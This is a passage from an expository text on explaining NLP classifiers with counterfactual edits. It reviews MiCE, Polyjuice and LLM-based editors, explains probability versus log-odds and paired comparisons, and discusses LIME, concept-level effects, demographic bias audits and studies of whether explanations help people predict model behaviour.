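*SparCAssist* (2022) describes a tool that replaces only words inside a rationale, using HotFlip or a language model that fills in blanks to find the replacements. This limit leaves the user far fewer edits to read, but if the rationale is wrong, the tool won't replace the words that matter unless the user marks them by hand.

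### What counts as a good edit

Researchers usually judge a method for producing edits by its *flip rate*, the share of edits that change the predicted class as intended, and by how fluent, plausible and close to the originals the new texts are.

For closeness, many count the words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the old text to the new one, and divide by the length of the old text. Others turn both texts into embeddings and measure how similar these are. Fluency is how natural the text reads as language. A common measure is *perplexity*, which is low when a language model finds each word easy to predict from the words before it:

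$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

Here, a text is *plausible* if someone could have written it in that setting and it describes something that could happen. (Jacovi and Goldberg used "plausible" for explanations that people find convincing.) A grammatical sentence can still be nonsense, so judging plausibility usually takes a human reader.

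The review from AllenNLP Interpret, "an interesting story about two lovers, I would recommend it to anyone!", shows how these aims conflict. Replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" flips the prediction and stays close to the original, but the result isn't fluent. Replacing it with "nobody" is just as close and reads well, but the prediction may not change. A safer way to flip the label is to write "a tedious story about two lovers, I would not recommend it to anyone!" That is fluent and plausible, but it takes three changes, and the user can't tell whether "tedious" or "not" changed the prediction.

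### MiCE: training a model to make the edits

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) tried to train a second model to write edits that flip the prediction, stay close to the original input and read fluently. To explain why a model predicted one label rather than another, their method, MiCE, looks for a small edit that produces the other label, which they call the contrast label. It needs the gradients of the model under study.

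In the first stage, they train the editor, a version of T5. They mask between 20% and 55% of each text, starting with the words that have the largest gradients for its label. The editor receives the label followed by the masked text and learns to restore the missing words. This teaches it which words go with which label in a given context.

The second stage searches for an edit to one particular text:

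1. MiCE masks some percentage of the text, again choosing the words with the largest gradients, and puts the contrast label in front.
2. The editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways, and the model under study scores each version.
3. A binary search over the percentage, from 0% to 55% in four steps, looks for the least masking that still produces the contrast label.
4. If no version has flipped the label, MiCE keeps the three with the highest probability of the contrast label and starts another round from those, up to three rounds in all.

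On film reviews, MiCE flipped every label and changed 17.3% of the words on average. On newsgroup posts, it flipped 99.2% of labels and changed 26.1% of the words. On RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, the figures were 91.5% and 33.1%. Without the training stage, MiCE still flipped 99.5% of the film review labels, but it changed 36.0% of the words. The search alone can therefore flip nearly every label on film reviews, and the training makes the edits smaller.

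Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's edits aren't strictly minimal, because it doesn't check whether part of an edit would have been enough to change the prediction. It also needs a lot of computation. Each round after the first runs the model under study 180 times, and editing one film review takes about 15 seconds.

One edit to a film review revealed that the model was using numerical ratings as a shortcut. The review praised the acting, called the film "fun" and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed the score to "4/10" and left the praise alone, and the prediction went from positive to negative. To see whether this was a wider pattern, Ross and colleagues took the 902 reviews whose predictions MiCE had flipped by changing at most about 5% of the words. They compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each word with how common the word was in the original reviews. When the target was "negative",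 the words it removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable", and "1" and "4" were among those it inserted. When the target was "positive", it removed "4/10" and "4" and inserted "10".

This is good evidence that the classifier had learned to use the scores, and that a score sometimes outweighs the rest of the review. It is less clear how often this happens, because the analysis covers only reviews that a tiny edit could flip. Changing a score is about the smallest edit a review allows, so these reviews will overstate the problem. Removing the score from every review that has one would give a better estimate.

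Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 reviews where the human edits had flipped the prediction. The edits were similar in size, with MiCE changing 17.9% of the words and people changing 14.9%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. This difference isn't a fault in either, because people had tried to change the correct label, while MiCE was designed to change the model's prediction. A text can therefore have several quite different small edits that flip its label.

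### Polyjuice: edits that ignore the model

Unlike MiCE, which produces only edits that flip the label, Polyjuice produces varied edits without using the model under study. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues built it by further training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The user gives it a sentence and, optionally, one of eight control codes that name a type of change, such as negation, insertion, deletion or a new quantity. Given "A dog is embraced by the woman" and the code for changing a single word, Polyjuice produced "A dog is attacked by the woman". The user can also leave blanks where the change should go.

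Crowd workers thought 76% to 86% of the outputs, depending on the dataset, were probably written by native speakers. But *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some outputs still contained placeholders for the blanks.

Polyjuice doesn't know the model's predictions, so, as Madsen and colleagues point out in their survey, its edits explain a particular model only once the user has run the model on them and selected them by their effect. Because the edits aren't all flips, they can also show how often a type of edit changes the prediction. Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice to negate hypotheses in 895 natural language inference pairs that a model had correctly labelled neutral. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the prediction to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing a word like "the" or "a" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Someone who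 tried only "not" would have missed this difference. Some of the changed predictions are correct, but many aren't.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether experts learn anything new from such edits. They recruited 13 graduate students who had worked with model explanations and had them study a model that predicts whether two questions are duplicates. In each round, a participant saw a pair of questions, the model's prediction and the scores from SHAP, a salience method that, like LIME, masks words and measures how the output changes. The participant then wrote up to ten edits, six on average, and saw the model's prediction for each. After that, the participant predicted the model's answers on six new edits. Two were random Polyjuice outputs, two were written by graduate students who were trying to surprise people, and two were Polyjuice outputs that a program had selected because the prediction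 changed much more or much less than the SHAP scores suggested.

Participants were wrong on 45% (±6 points) of the surprising Polyjuice edits, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. In one pair, replacing "friend" with "woman" in "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" changed the answer to "not duplicate", although "friend" had a low score. The participants' own experiments had been narrow, with 84% of their edits changing words whose scores were in the top 15%. Surprising edits written by students also caused many errors, but writing them for 20 original examples took one and a half to two hours.

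The error rate was high partly because the program picked edits that contradicted the SHAP scores, which misled anyone who relied on them. The study still shows that experts who have salience scores and try half a dozen edits of their own can have large gaps in their knowledge of a model. It didn't test whether seeing the surprising edits would fill those gaps.

### Large language models as editors

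Polyjuice was trained on pairs of sentences, and *TIGTEC* (2023) objects that such pairs don't exist for every task. Without special training, a large language model can follow a written request to change a text so that its label flips. FIZLE, by Amrita Bhattacharjee and colleagues, works this way. In one version, the language model first lists the words it rates as important. When Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FitCF*, tried this with Llama3-8B on news items, in 64.5% of cases the list included words that weren't in the text.

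Their first alternative, ZeroCF, gets the words from a BERT classifier trained on the task. A salience method scores each word for BERT's prediction, and ZeroCF puts the highest-scoring words in the language model's prompt. FitCF also adds eight or ten worked examples to the prompt. To make them, it clusters similar texts in the dataset, takes typical texts from each cluster, edits them with ZeroCF and keeps the edits that flip BERT's label.

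With Llama3-8B on film-review sentences, FIZLE flipped 95.5% of the labels and FitCF at least 99.8%, whichever salience method it used. Qwen2.5-72B did much worse on news topics, where FIZLE flipped 21.5%, ZeroCF between 17% and 25%, and FitCF between 39% and 77%. Wang and colleagues write that FitCF consistently beats ZeroCF, but their results include exceptions. With Llama3-8B and SHAP on news topics, for example, ZeroCF flipped 98% of the labels and FitCF 94%.

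These figures are weaker evidence about the BERT classifier than they may appear, because the language model that wrote each edit also decided whether the label had flipped. They therefore measure how often a model assigns a new label to its own edit, which is close to asking a model to explain its own answers, a separate line of research. This may also be why the largest model scored so badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that it understands context better and is less easily led to a new label. If so, its flip rate is low partly because it labelled its edits more strictly.

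The salience scores seem to matter less than the worked examples. With Qwen2.5-72B and LIME on news topics, FitCF flipped 45% of labels. Leaving out the important words when making the examples lowered the rate to 40.7%, and halving the number of examples lowered it to 18%.

The original film-review sentences had a perplexity of about 310, compared with 151 for the edits by Llama3-8B with FitCF and LIME. The drop is more likely due to the language model replacing idiosyncratic phrases with predictable ones than to greater fluency, the usual interpretation of lower perplexity. Such replacements move the edits away from the kind of text the classifier normally sees.

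In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model proposes an edit and a separate BERT classifier labels it, so the flip rates do measure changes in the predictions of the model under study. If the label hasn't changed to the target, the language model gets feedback and tries again, and the process stops at the first success. The feedback can be BERT's confidence, a list of salient words, the language model's own written critique, or a combination of these. Wang and colleagues report that, averaged over all their tests, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% relative to three earlier methods, while similarity to the original text fell by only 4.95%.

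That average hides a much worse trade-off on news topics. With Qwen3-32B as the editor, the results were:

| Method | Flip rate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one attempt | 16.4% | 0.864 |
| iFlip with written critique | 73.2% | 0.536 |
| iFlip with combined feedback | 97.5% | 0.465 |

FIZLE's average similarity probably includes the many edits that failed because they changed too little, which would make its successful edits look closer to the originals than they are. But at a similarity of 0.465, iFlip has probably rewritten much of the article. That may be the only way to turn a sports report into a business report, but a classifier should label such a different article differently, so the flip shows little about which words in the original mattered. Wang and colleagues also count any change of label as a flip, whereas MiCE had to reach one particular label, so the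 two methods' flip rates aren't directly comparable on tasks with more than two classes.

Most of iFlip's advantage appears to come from trying repeatedly. With OLMo2-7B as the editor, a single FIZLE attempt flipped 30.8% of the news items, while repeated attempts without any feedback flipped 74.2%. Feedback naming the words SHAP ranked most important raised this to 80.2%, but naming random words raised it almost as much, to 79.4%. When the editor changed the premises in natural language inference, feedback naming random words had a flip rate of 67.2%, compared with 66.0% for the best real feedback. So a high flip rate doesn't show that the editor has identified what the classifier relies on.

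Participants preferred iFlip's edits to FIZLE's, with overall satisfaction averaging 5.13 against 2.93 on a six-point scale, but the study had three participants and ten news items. Neither the study nor the main comparison included FitCF, although two of the researchers had worked on both iFlip and FitCF.

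## How do you get from one edit to a claim about the model?

A flip rate leaves out edits that shift a model's probabilities without changing the predicted class, but those shifts are also evidence of what the model relies on. Even a large shift is evidence from only one text, so to make a claim about the model, a researcher has to repeat the edit in other texts and see how much the effect varies.

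### Probability and log-odds

Suppose an edit changes the probability of some class from $p$ to $p'$. The obvious measure of its effect is the change in probability,

$$\Delta p = p' - p.$$

The main alternative is the change in log-odds,

$$\Delta L = \log\frac{p'}{1-p'} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

These measures can disagree about which edit had the larger effect:

| Before | After | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
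|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 | +0.95 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | +0.0009 | +2.30 |

Moving a predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.98 cuts the probability left for the other classes from 5% to 2%. The odds rise by a factor of about 2.6, compared with 1.5 for the larger move from 0.50 to 0.60.

Probability is the right thing to plot when decisions depend directly on it. If moderators read every comment that a classifier scores above 0.55, an edit that raises a comment's score from 0.50 to 0.60 means they will read it, while they would read a comment that goes from 0.95 to 0.98 either way.

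Log-odds are better than probabilities for comparing how strongly the same word affects predictions in different texts. In the simple additive classifier from earlier, a word that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises 0.95 only to 0.99. On a plot of probabilities, the word's effect would look about nine times as large in the first text, although the classifier treated the word identically in both. Neural networks process words in more complicated ways, but most neural classifiers also convert scores of this kind into probabilities as their last step. Part of the difference between two probability changes may therefore come only from the texts' starting probabilities.

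Log-odds have the opposite weakness. They make the move from 0.999 to 0.9999 look like the largest effect in the table, though hardly anyone using the classifier would notice it. A scatter plot of the probability after the edit against the probability before it shows both where each text started and how far it moved, so you don't have to choose between the two measures.

### The same edit in many texts

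If someone makes the same change in $n$ texts, the average effect is

$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i') - f(x_i)\big),$$

where $f$ is the probability or the log-odds of the chosen class. The formula compares each edited text with its own original. This matters because texts usually differ from one another much more than an edit changes them.

Suppose 100 reviews have probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.30, and an edit lowers them by about 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the researcher compares each review with its own edited version, the standard error of the average change (its typical error from one sample of reviews to the next) is $0.05/\sqrt{100} = 0.005$, a tenth of the effect. If the researcher instead compared 100 edited reviews with 100 different unedited ones, the standard error would be about 0.042, and the same effect would be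 hard to tell from chance.

Without pairs, the average can also be wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found such an error in their own data. They gave five language models job applications, loan files and emergency cases, varying only the person's name to signal race and gender. When they reran some of the job applications with reworded instructions, the new wording appeared to bias the models against Black applicants, with a raw difference of 0.32. But in that subset, Black and White names had appeared on different applications. On shared applications, the effect of the rewording was only 0.01.

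The spread of the individual effects matters as well as their average. An edit has an average effect of zero if it never changes a prediction, but also if it raises half the predictions by 0.3 and lowers the other half by 0.3. A plot with one dot for each pair distinguishes these cases well, but the standard error doesn't, because it shrinks as the researcher adds texts, whatever the spread.

When the effects vary widely, the next step is to look for a group of texts, often called a slice, in which they agree. For example, inserting "unpredictable" into 80 film reviews and 20 car reviews might raise the probability of "positive" by 0.10 in each film review but lower it by 0.20 in each car review, where the word describes the steering. Someone who reported only the overall average of +0.04 would conclude that the model treats "unpredictable" as mild praise, which is the wrong direction for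 every car review.

Tenney and colleagues used slices in a 2020 test of a coreference model, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. They loaded Winogender, a set of sentences that each mention a person by occupation (such as "technician"), another person (such as "customer") and a pronoun for one of them. They selected sentences in which the pronoun referred to the person with the occupation and fewer than 25% of US workers in that occupation were women. On this slice, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5%.

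The restriction on the right answer is essential. A model that tends not to connect "she" with "technician" will make mistakes when "she" is the technician, but the same tendency helps it when "she" is the customer. Averaging over both kinds of sentence could therefore make the model look almost unbiased. The figures describe one model from 2020 and aren't a guide to current systems, but an average can still hide bias in this way.

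Slicing can also mislead, because anyone who tries enough slices will eventually find one in which the average reverses by chance. It is safer to choose the slices before looking at the results, as Tenney and colleagues could with the occupation figures, or to check a surprising slice on new texts.

### LIME: many deletions from one text

LIME, one of the salience methods in LIT, summarises many deletions from one text by fitting a linear model to the classifier's outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) choose at random how many words to delete from each copy of the text and which ones, and give more weight to copies closer to the original. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) puts the number of copies at 1,000 and notes that deleting a word removes every occurrence of it.

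In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is a copy of the original text $x$ with some words missing, $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the class being explained, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which words remain in the copy. $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of $g$ are the salience scores, and LIME limits how many can be non-zero so that a person can read the result.

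The review with "superb" and "moving" from the discussion of deletion shows what the summary adds. Each of the two words was worth 2 points of log-odds and the rest of the review −1, so deleting either word alone didn't flip the label. Suppose LIME ran the classifier on all four combinations of the two words and weighted them equally. It would give each word a coefficient of 0.34:

| Words kept | Log-odds | Actual probability | Linear model's estimate |
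|---|---|---|---|
| both | 3 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| one | 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| neither | −1 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

LIME's coefficients correctly show that both words matter, because some of the copies lack both. But deleting one word from the full review lowers the probability by 0.22, and deleting the remaining one lowers it by a further 0.46. The coefficient is the average of these two drops, so it isn't the effect of any actual edit. The linear model also gives the original review an impossible probability of 1.01. Giving more weight to copies near the original, as LIME does, would bring the coefficient closer to 0.22. Fitting log-odds instead of probabilities would remove the error for this classifier, with a coefficient of exactly 2 for each word.

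A linear model has only one coefficient for "not", so changing the scale would not help with the gangster-movie sentences, where the effect of "not" seemed to depend on its neighbour. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin acknowledge that a linear explanation can fail when a classifier is strongly non-linear even for inputs close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the user the result.

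The best-known example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of posts it hadn't trained on, but for one post LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", header words with no connection to either subject. That explanation covers only one prediction, but combining it with the training data gives much stronger evidence for a broader claim. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". The paper also proposes a way to choose a small, varied set of predictions to explain, so that users can get an impression of the whole model without reading hundreds of explanations.

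Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same text can give different scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to this, but ten years later *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as still popular "despite documented instability across repeated runs". Anyone basing a claim on a LIME score should therefore run LIME several times. Implementations also differ in how they delete a word. In its analysis of LIME, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) replaces each deleted word with a marker for an unknown word, and a classifier may react to the marker as well as to the missing word.

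### From words to concepts

Deleting words can't show how much bad food lowers a restaurant's predicted rating, because reviewers complain about food in many different ways and no single word appears in all of them. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) instead paid crowd workers to edit whole opinions in 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. The workers rewrote each review to make its implied opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or absent, while keeping everything else the same.

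In an invented example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has four stars. Changing "Excellent lobster and decor" to "Terrible lobster, excellent decor" lowers the rating to two.

The full dataset has 15,089 texts. Five workers checked which opinions each text expressed, and five rated it from one to five stars. The edits were often extensive, so they were worth checking, but for 99% of them a majority of the checkers found the intended effect on the opinion.

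For one pair of reviews that differ only in their opinion of the food, the individual effect on a model $\mathcal{N}$ is

$$\mathcal{N}\big(x^{\text{good food}}\big) - \mathcal{N}\big(x^{\text{bad food}}\big).$$

Averaging this over all such pairs gives the concept's average effect. People also rated the edited reviews, so Abraham and colleagues could compute the same average for the human ratings. The table gives the effects, in stars, of changing an opinion from negative to positive. The model is a BERT classifier trained to predict the ratings.

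| Opinion | Effect on BERT's rating | Effect on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model has captured the real effects. That seems right for food and noise, and BERT ranks the four opinions in the same order as people do. But it reacts about 45% more strongly than people do to service and about 37% more strongly to ambiance. One possible reason is that restaurants with rude waiters tend to have other faults, so BERT may have learned to treat a complaint about service as a sign of a bad restaurant.

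These averages also depend on which reviews go into them. In the human ratings, removing a complaint about the food adds 1.37 stars on average, and adding praise where the review didn't mention food adds 1.02. The two steps total 2.39 stars, but going straight from complaint to praise adds only 1.84. The steps would have to add up if all three averages came from the same set of reviews, but each comes from a different set of pairs.

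CEBaB's main purpose was to test methods that estimate a concept's effect without edited reviews. The simplest method takes the average prediction for reviews that praise the food and subtracts the average for reviews that criticise it. This has the same flaw as the unpaired comparison of job applications, because reviews that praise the food probably also praise the service more often. Other methods look for the concept inside the network or train a second model that lacks it.

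For each review, Abraham and colleagues compared the estimated effect of an edit with the effect of the real edit. Most of the methods did worse than a crude substitute for editing, which finds a different, unedited review with the desired combination of opinions and takes the difference between the model's predictions for the two reviews. Only two of the other methods matched it on any measure. These results are for sentiment models from 2022, and better estimators may exist now, but the results are still a good argument for making the real edit whenever practical.

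### Identity terms and toxicity scores

Researchers often use the same approach to test for bias, changing a reference to a group of people and checking whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, by Zee Fryer and colleagues at Google, applied it in 2022 to Perspective, a service that estimates the probability that readers will find a comment toxic. They took 200 real comments that mentioned Islam and that at most 10% of human annotators had considered toxic. They then removed the reference to Islam by deleting words from a list, swapping in Christian equivalents, or asking the large language model LaMDA to "make this not about Muslims".

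Three of the researchers read the results and kept an edit only if it was fluent, no longer mentioned Islam, deserved the same toxicity label and still had a similar meaning. That left 33% of the deletions, 84.5% of the swaps and 62.3% of LaMDA's rewrites. Toxicity scores fell by an average of 0.17 after deletion, 0.15 after LaMDA's rewrites and 0.08 after swaps. So harmless comments tended to get higher toxicity scores when they mentioned Islam.

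How much higher the toxicity score is depends on the text used for comparison. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" measures the difference between mentioning two religions, while deleting "Muslim" measures the effect of mentioning Islam rather than no religion. Fryer and colleagues suggest that Perspective may have treated any mention of religion as a sign of toxicity, in which case a swap would reveal only part of the effect. A claim such as "the model penalises references to Islam" is therefore incomplete without the comparison.

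The three averages aren't strictly comparable, though, because each covers only the comments on which that method worked. Deletion worked mainly on easy comments, such as those in which "Muslim" was an adjective the sentence didn't need. Swaps also worked on 98.5% of those comments, so the two methods could have been compared on the comments where both worked.

In a smaller test on other groups, with 36 to 48 comments per group, the score fell by 0.25 when LaMDA rewrote comments to remove references to gay, lesbian or bisexual people, by 0.11 for Jewish people and by 0.10 for transgender people. Fryer and colleagues note that an average change in score may mean little to users. If a website removes comments that score above a threshold, only changes that cross it affect anyone. They still recommend looking at smaller changes, which can reveal a bias before it affects users.

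These results are from 2022, and Perspective was a classifier built for one task. The 2026 audits of language models use the same kind of edit and mostly find much smaller effects, but they test different decisions.

### Patients who differ only in race or sex

An exception is a clinical audit from September 2026 that reports large effects. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question as written, then again with each of six openings that described a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The answer changed in 1,097 (20.3%) of the 5,400 comparisons with the original question.

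The rates for the six models range from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B, and they average 36%. Every model made the same number of comparisons, so the overall rate should also be 36%, but the reported rate is different. Purkayastha and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

The edit is also a poor test of how race and sex affect the model's answers. It adds an opening that describes a patient to questions that often describe one already. One question began, in effect, with a 45-year-old white male who presents with a 25-year-old woman. A model that changes its answer may be responding to the garbled description rather than to race or sex. Purkayastha and colleagues recognise this and call the audit a stress test. Comparing the six versions with one another, rather than with the original question, would have kept the clumsy opening constant and isolated race and sex better.

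Language models often change their answers when nothing in the question has changed. The largest gap in the evidence is that the audit doesn't report how often this happened, even though it used a setting that makes answers partly random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this rate on 16 invented patients in *Instability Floors*. Their main model changed its decision in 8.7% of repeat comparisons, and the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The tasks were different, so these rates can't be subtracted from 20.3%, but they show that a fifth of answers could change without any bias.

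The reverse mistake is just as easy. Suppose a model gives a painkiller to one patient with probability $p_0$ and to an otherwise identical patient with probability $p_1$. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected share of changed decisions is

$$\underbrace{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}_{\text{random disagreement}} + (p_1-p_0)^2.$$

If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, random disagreement accounts for 0.49 and the bias adds only 0.01. A difference that would deprive one patient in ten of treatment therefore barely affects the number of changed answers. The average of the signed differences, with +1 for a painkiller gained and −1 for one lost, would be 0.10. But as described earlier, biases in opposite directions can cancel out in that average.

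*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used signed, paired differences and also measured the random disagreement. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 50 cases written by a clinician and six they wrote themselves. In each case, they varied whether the patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews compared each answer with the same model's answer to the same case when the patient was a White man.

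None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. Correcting within each model separately, which is less strict, left six differences significant, all favouring Black patients. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer more often than asking the same question again did, by a median of half a percentage point.

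The conclusion about opioids is weaker. Nine of the 17 model settings tested on the 50 cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. In those settings, another group's rate could be at most five points higher, so we can learn little from a small difference. Log-odds are meant to undo this compression near 1, but converting the rates wouldn't help much here, because with so few refusals the log-odds would be very uncertain. Cases in which the models are more divided would make a better test.

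Their own six cases also show how a group difference can come from a single edit. When names were the only cue, one model, gemma3 12B, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. Two names stood for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. The other patients' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for White men, the study would have seemed to show a bias against them.

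Vohra and Ravikiran's name test supports a similar conclusion outside pain treatment and with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and emergency care was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On job applications, for example, the models rated Black applicants only 0.047 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale.

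A result like this is informative only if the test could have detected a bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the rankings of emergency patients. When they added a gap of 0.50 places, their analysis estimated 0.48. When they added 0.10, it estimated 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. The test could therefore easily have missed a small bias in those rankings, though it would have caught a large one. For comparison, candidates gained about 0.11 places just from being listed first.

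## Do people understand a model better after experimenting with it?

Someone who has spent half an hour editing reviews in LIT will probably have an opinion about what the classifier relies on. Researchers test such opinions by asking people to predict what the model will do with texts they haven't seen before. *Simulatability* is how well people can do this.

### Predicting a model's output

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used two versions of the test. In forward simulation, participants study some of the model's predictions and then predict its output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with the model's prediction and then predict the model's output for an edited version. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) added a task in which participants edit a text themselves to make the model less confident.

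When participants predict outputs, their score is the share of guesses that match the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. People can score well on this without knowing anything about the model. Suppose a classifier with two classes labels a share $a$ of texts correctly. A participant who has never seen the classifier just gives the label that seems true, and is right for a share $h$. If their mistakes are unrelated, the participant's guesses match the classifier's labels for a share

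$$ha + (1-h)(1-a)$$

of the texts. With $h = 0.95$ and $a = 0.90$, this is 0.86, so anyone who can read a film review could appear to understand a good sentiment classifier. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs so that the model was right about only half of them. With $a = 0.5$, the formula gives 0.5 for any $h$. They also made sure that half of the edits in counterfactual simulation changed the prediction.

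The participants were 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics, who worked with film-review sentences or census records. Each student predicted the model's outputs without explanations, then saw one of five kinds of explanation and predicted the same items again. On film reviews, accuracy started at 62.7%. None of the explanations changed it by more than four points, and the margins of error were 9 to 13 points.

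One of the five explanations was a chain of edits that led from the original text to a version with the opposite label, with the model's score at each step. These edits were generated automatically, whereas a LIT user makes them by hand. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 1.9 points with these chains, but the margin of error was 13 points, so the true effect could have been a sizeable gain or loss.

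Two results did reach statistical significance. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11.3 points, and explanations that pointed to a similar example raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points. But Hase and Bansal, who also advise caution, made 20 such comparisons, so about one would be expected to reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped.

One of their test items shows why salience scores may not help people predict the effect of an edit. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. Only 7 of 13 responses were right after participants had seen explanations. LIME had listed all three words that the edit replaced, but with very small weights. It calculated those weights by deleting words, so they contained no information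 about how "devoid" would affect the prediction. The edited sentence is also nonsense, so studying real reviews would not prepare someone for it.

### Guessing and editing hotel reviews

Hase and Bansal's participants couldn't try inputs of their own. Arora and colleagues allowed this in an experiment with 173 online workers and two models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, and the other was a BERT classifier. People can tell fake reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, while both models are right almost 90% of the time. The models must therefore use clues that most people miss, which makes them well suited to testing whether explanations convey anything new.

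Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each training review, the participant first guessed the model's label. The screen then showed the label, the model's confidence and, for most groups, highlights on the words that an explanation method rated as important. The participant then had up to three minutes to flip the label by editing the review, and the prediction, confidence and highlights updated after each edit. Edits could not change what the review conveyed about the stay, so a participant could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but couldn't add a complaint about the staff.

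A test review followed every two training reviews and worked the same way, but without highlights. The two kinds of review were alternated because some of Hase and Bansal's students had complained that they found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time of the test.

The table gives the results for each group of about 25 people. The last column shows how far participants' edits lowered the model's confidence in its original label, in percentage points.

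| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Label flips in training | Label flips at test | Fall in confidence at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
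| BERT, weights from a linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, the same weights and a word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

With the linear model, the highlights helped participants flip more than four times as many labels in training as the group without highlights. Once the highlights disappeared, the two groups flipped about the same number. The three-point difference in confidence may be real, but the evidence is weak. Arora and colleagues call the difference significant at the 5% level, while their table of estimated effects gives a range from −0.2 to 6.0 and marks the difference as significant only at the 10% level.

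For BERT, the only explanation that clearly helped during the test combined highlights with a list of words. To make it, Arora and colleagues collected BERT's predictions on 13,700 further hotel reviews and trained a linear model to imitate them. The linear model agreed with BERT on 88.2% of those reviews. Its weights determined the highlights, and participants also saw the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake". These participants then flipped 31.6% of test labels, compared with 12.4% for people without an explanation. About one in five of their edits used a word from the list.

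The list may have worked because it describes BERT's behaviour across many reviews, whereas LIME and integrated gradients describe one prediction at a time. Forty words are also easier to remember than highlights scattered over 20 reviews. Still, it is surprising that people learned more about how to shift BERT's predictions from a crude copy of BERT than from two methods that analyse BERT directly.

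### Why the guesses stayed close to chance

None of the explanations made participants significantly better at guessing the models' labels, even though participants tried an average of 7.5 edits per review, or about 225 predictions over the session. The groups scored between 53.1% and 60.5%, and random guessing would get about 50% because half the reviews are fake. This small advantage may come from participants' own ability to spot fake reviews rather than from understanding the models. By the formula for matching guesses, someone who has never seen BERT but can spot fake reviews 60% of the time would score 58%.

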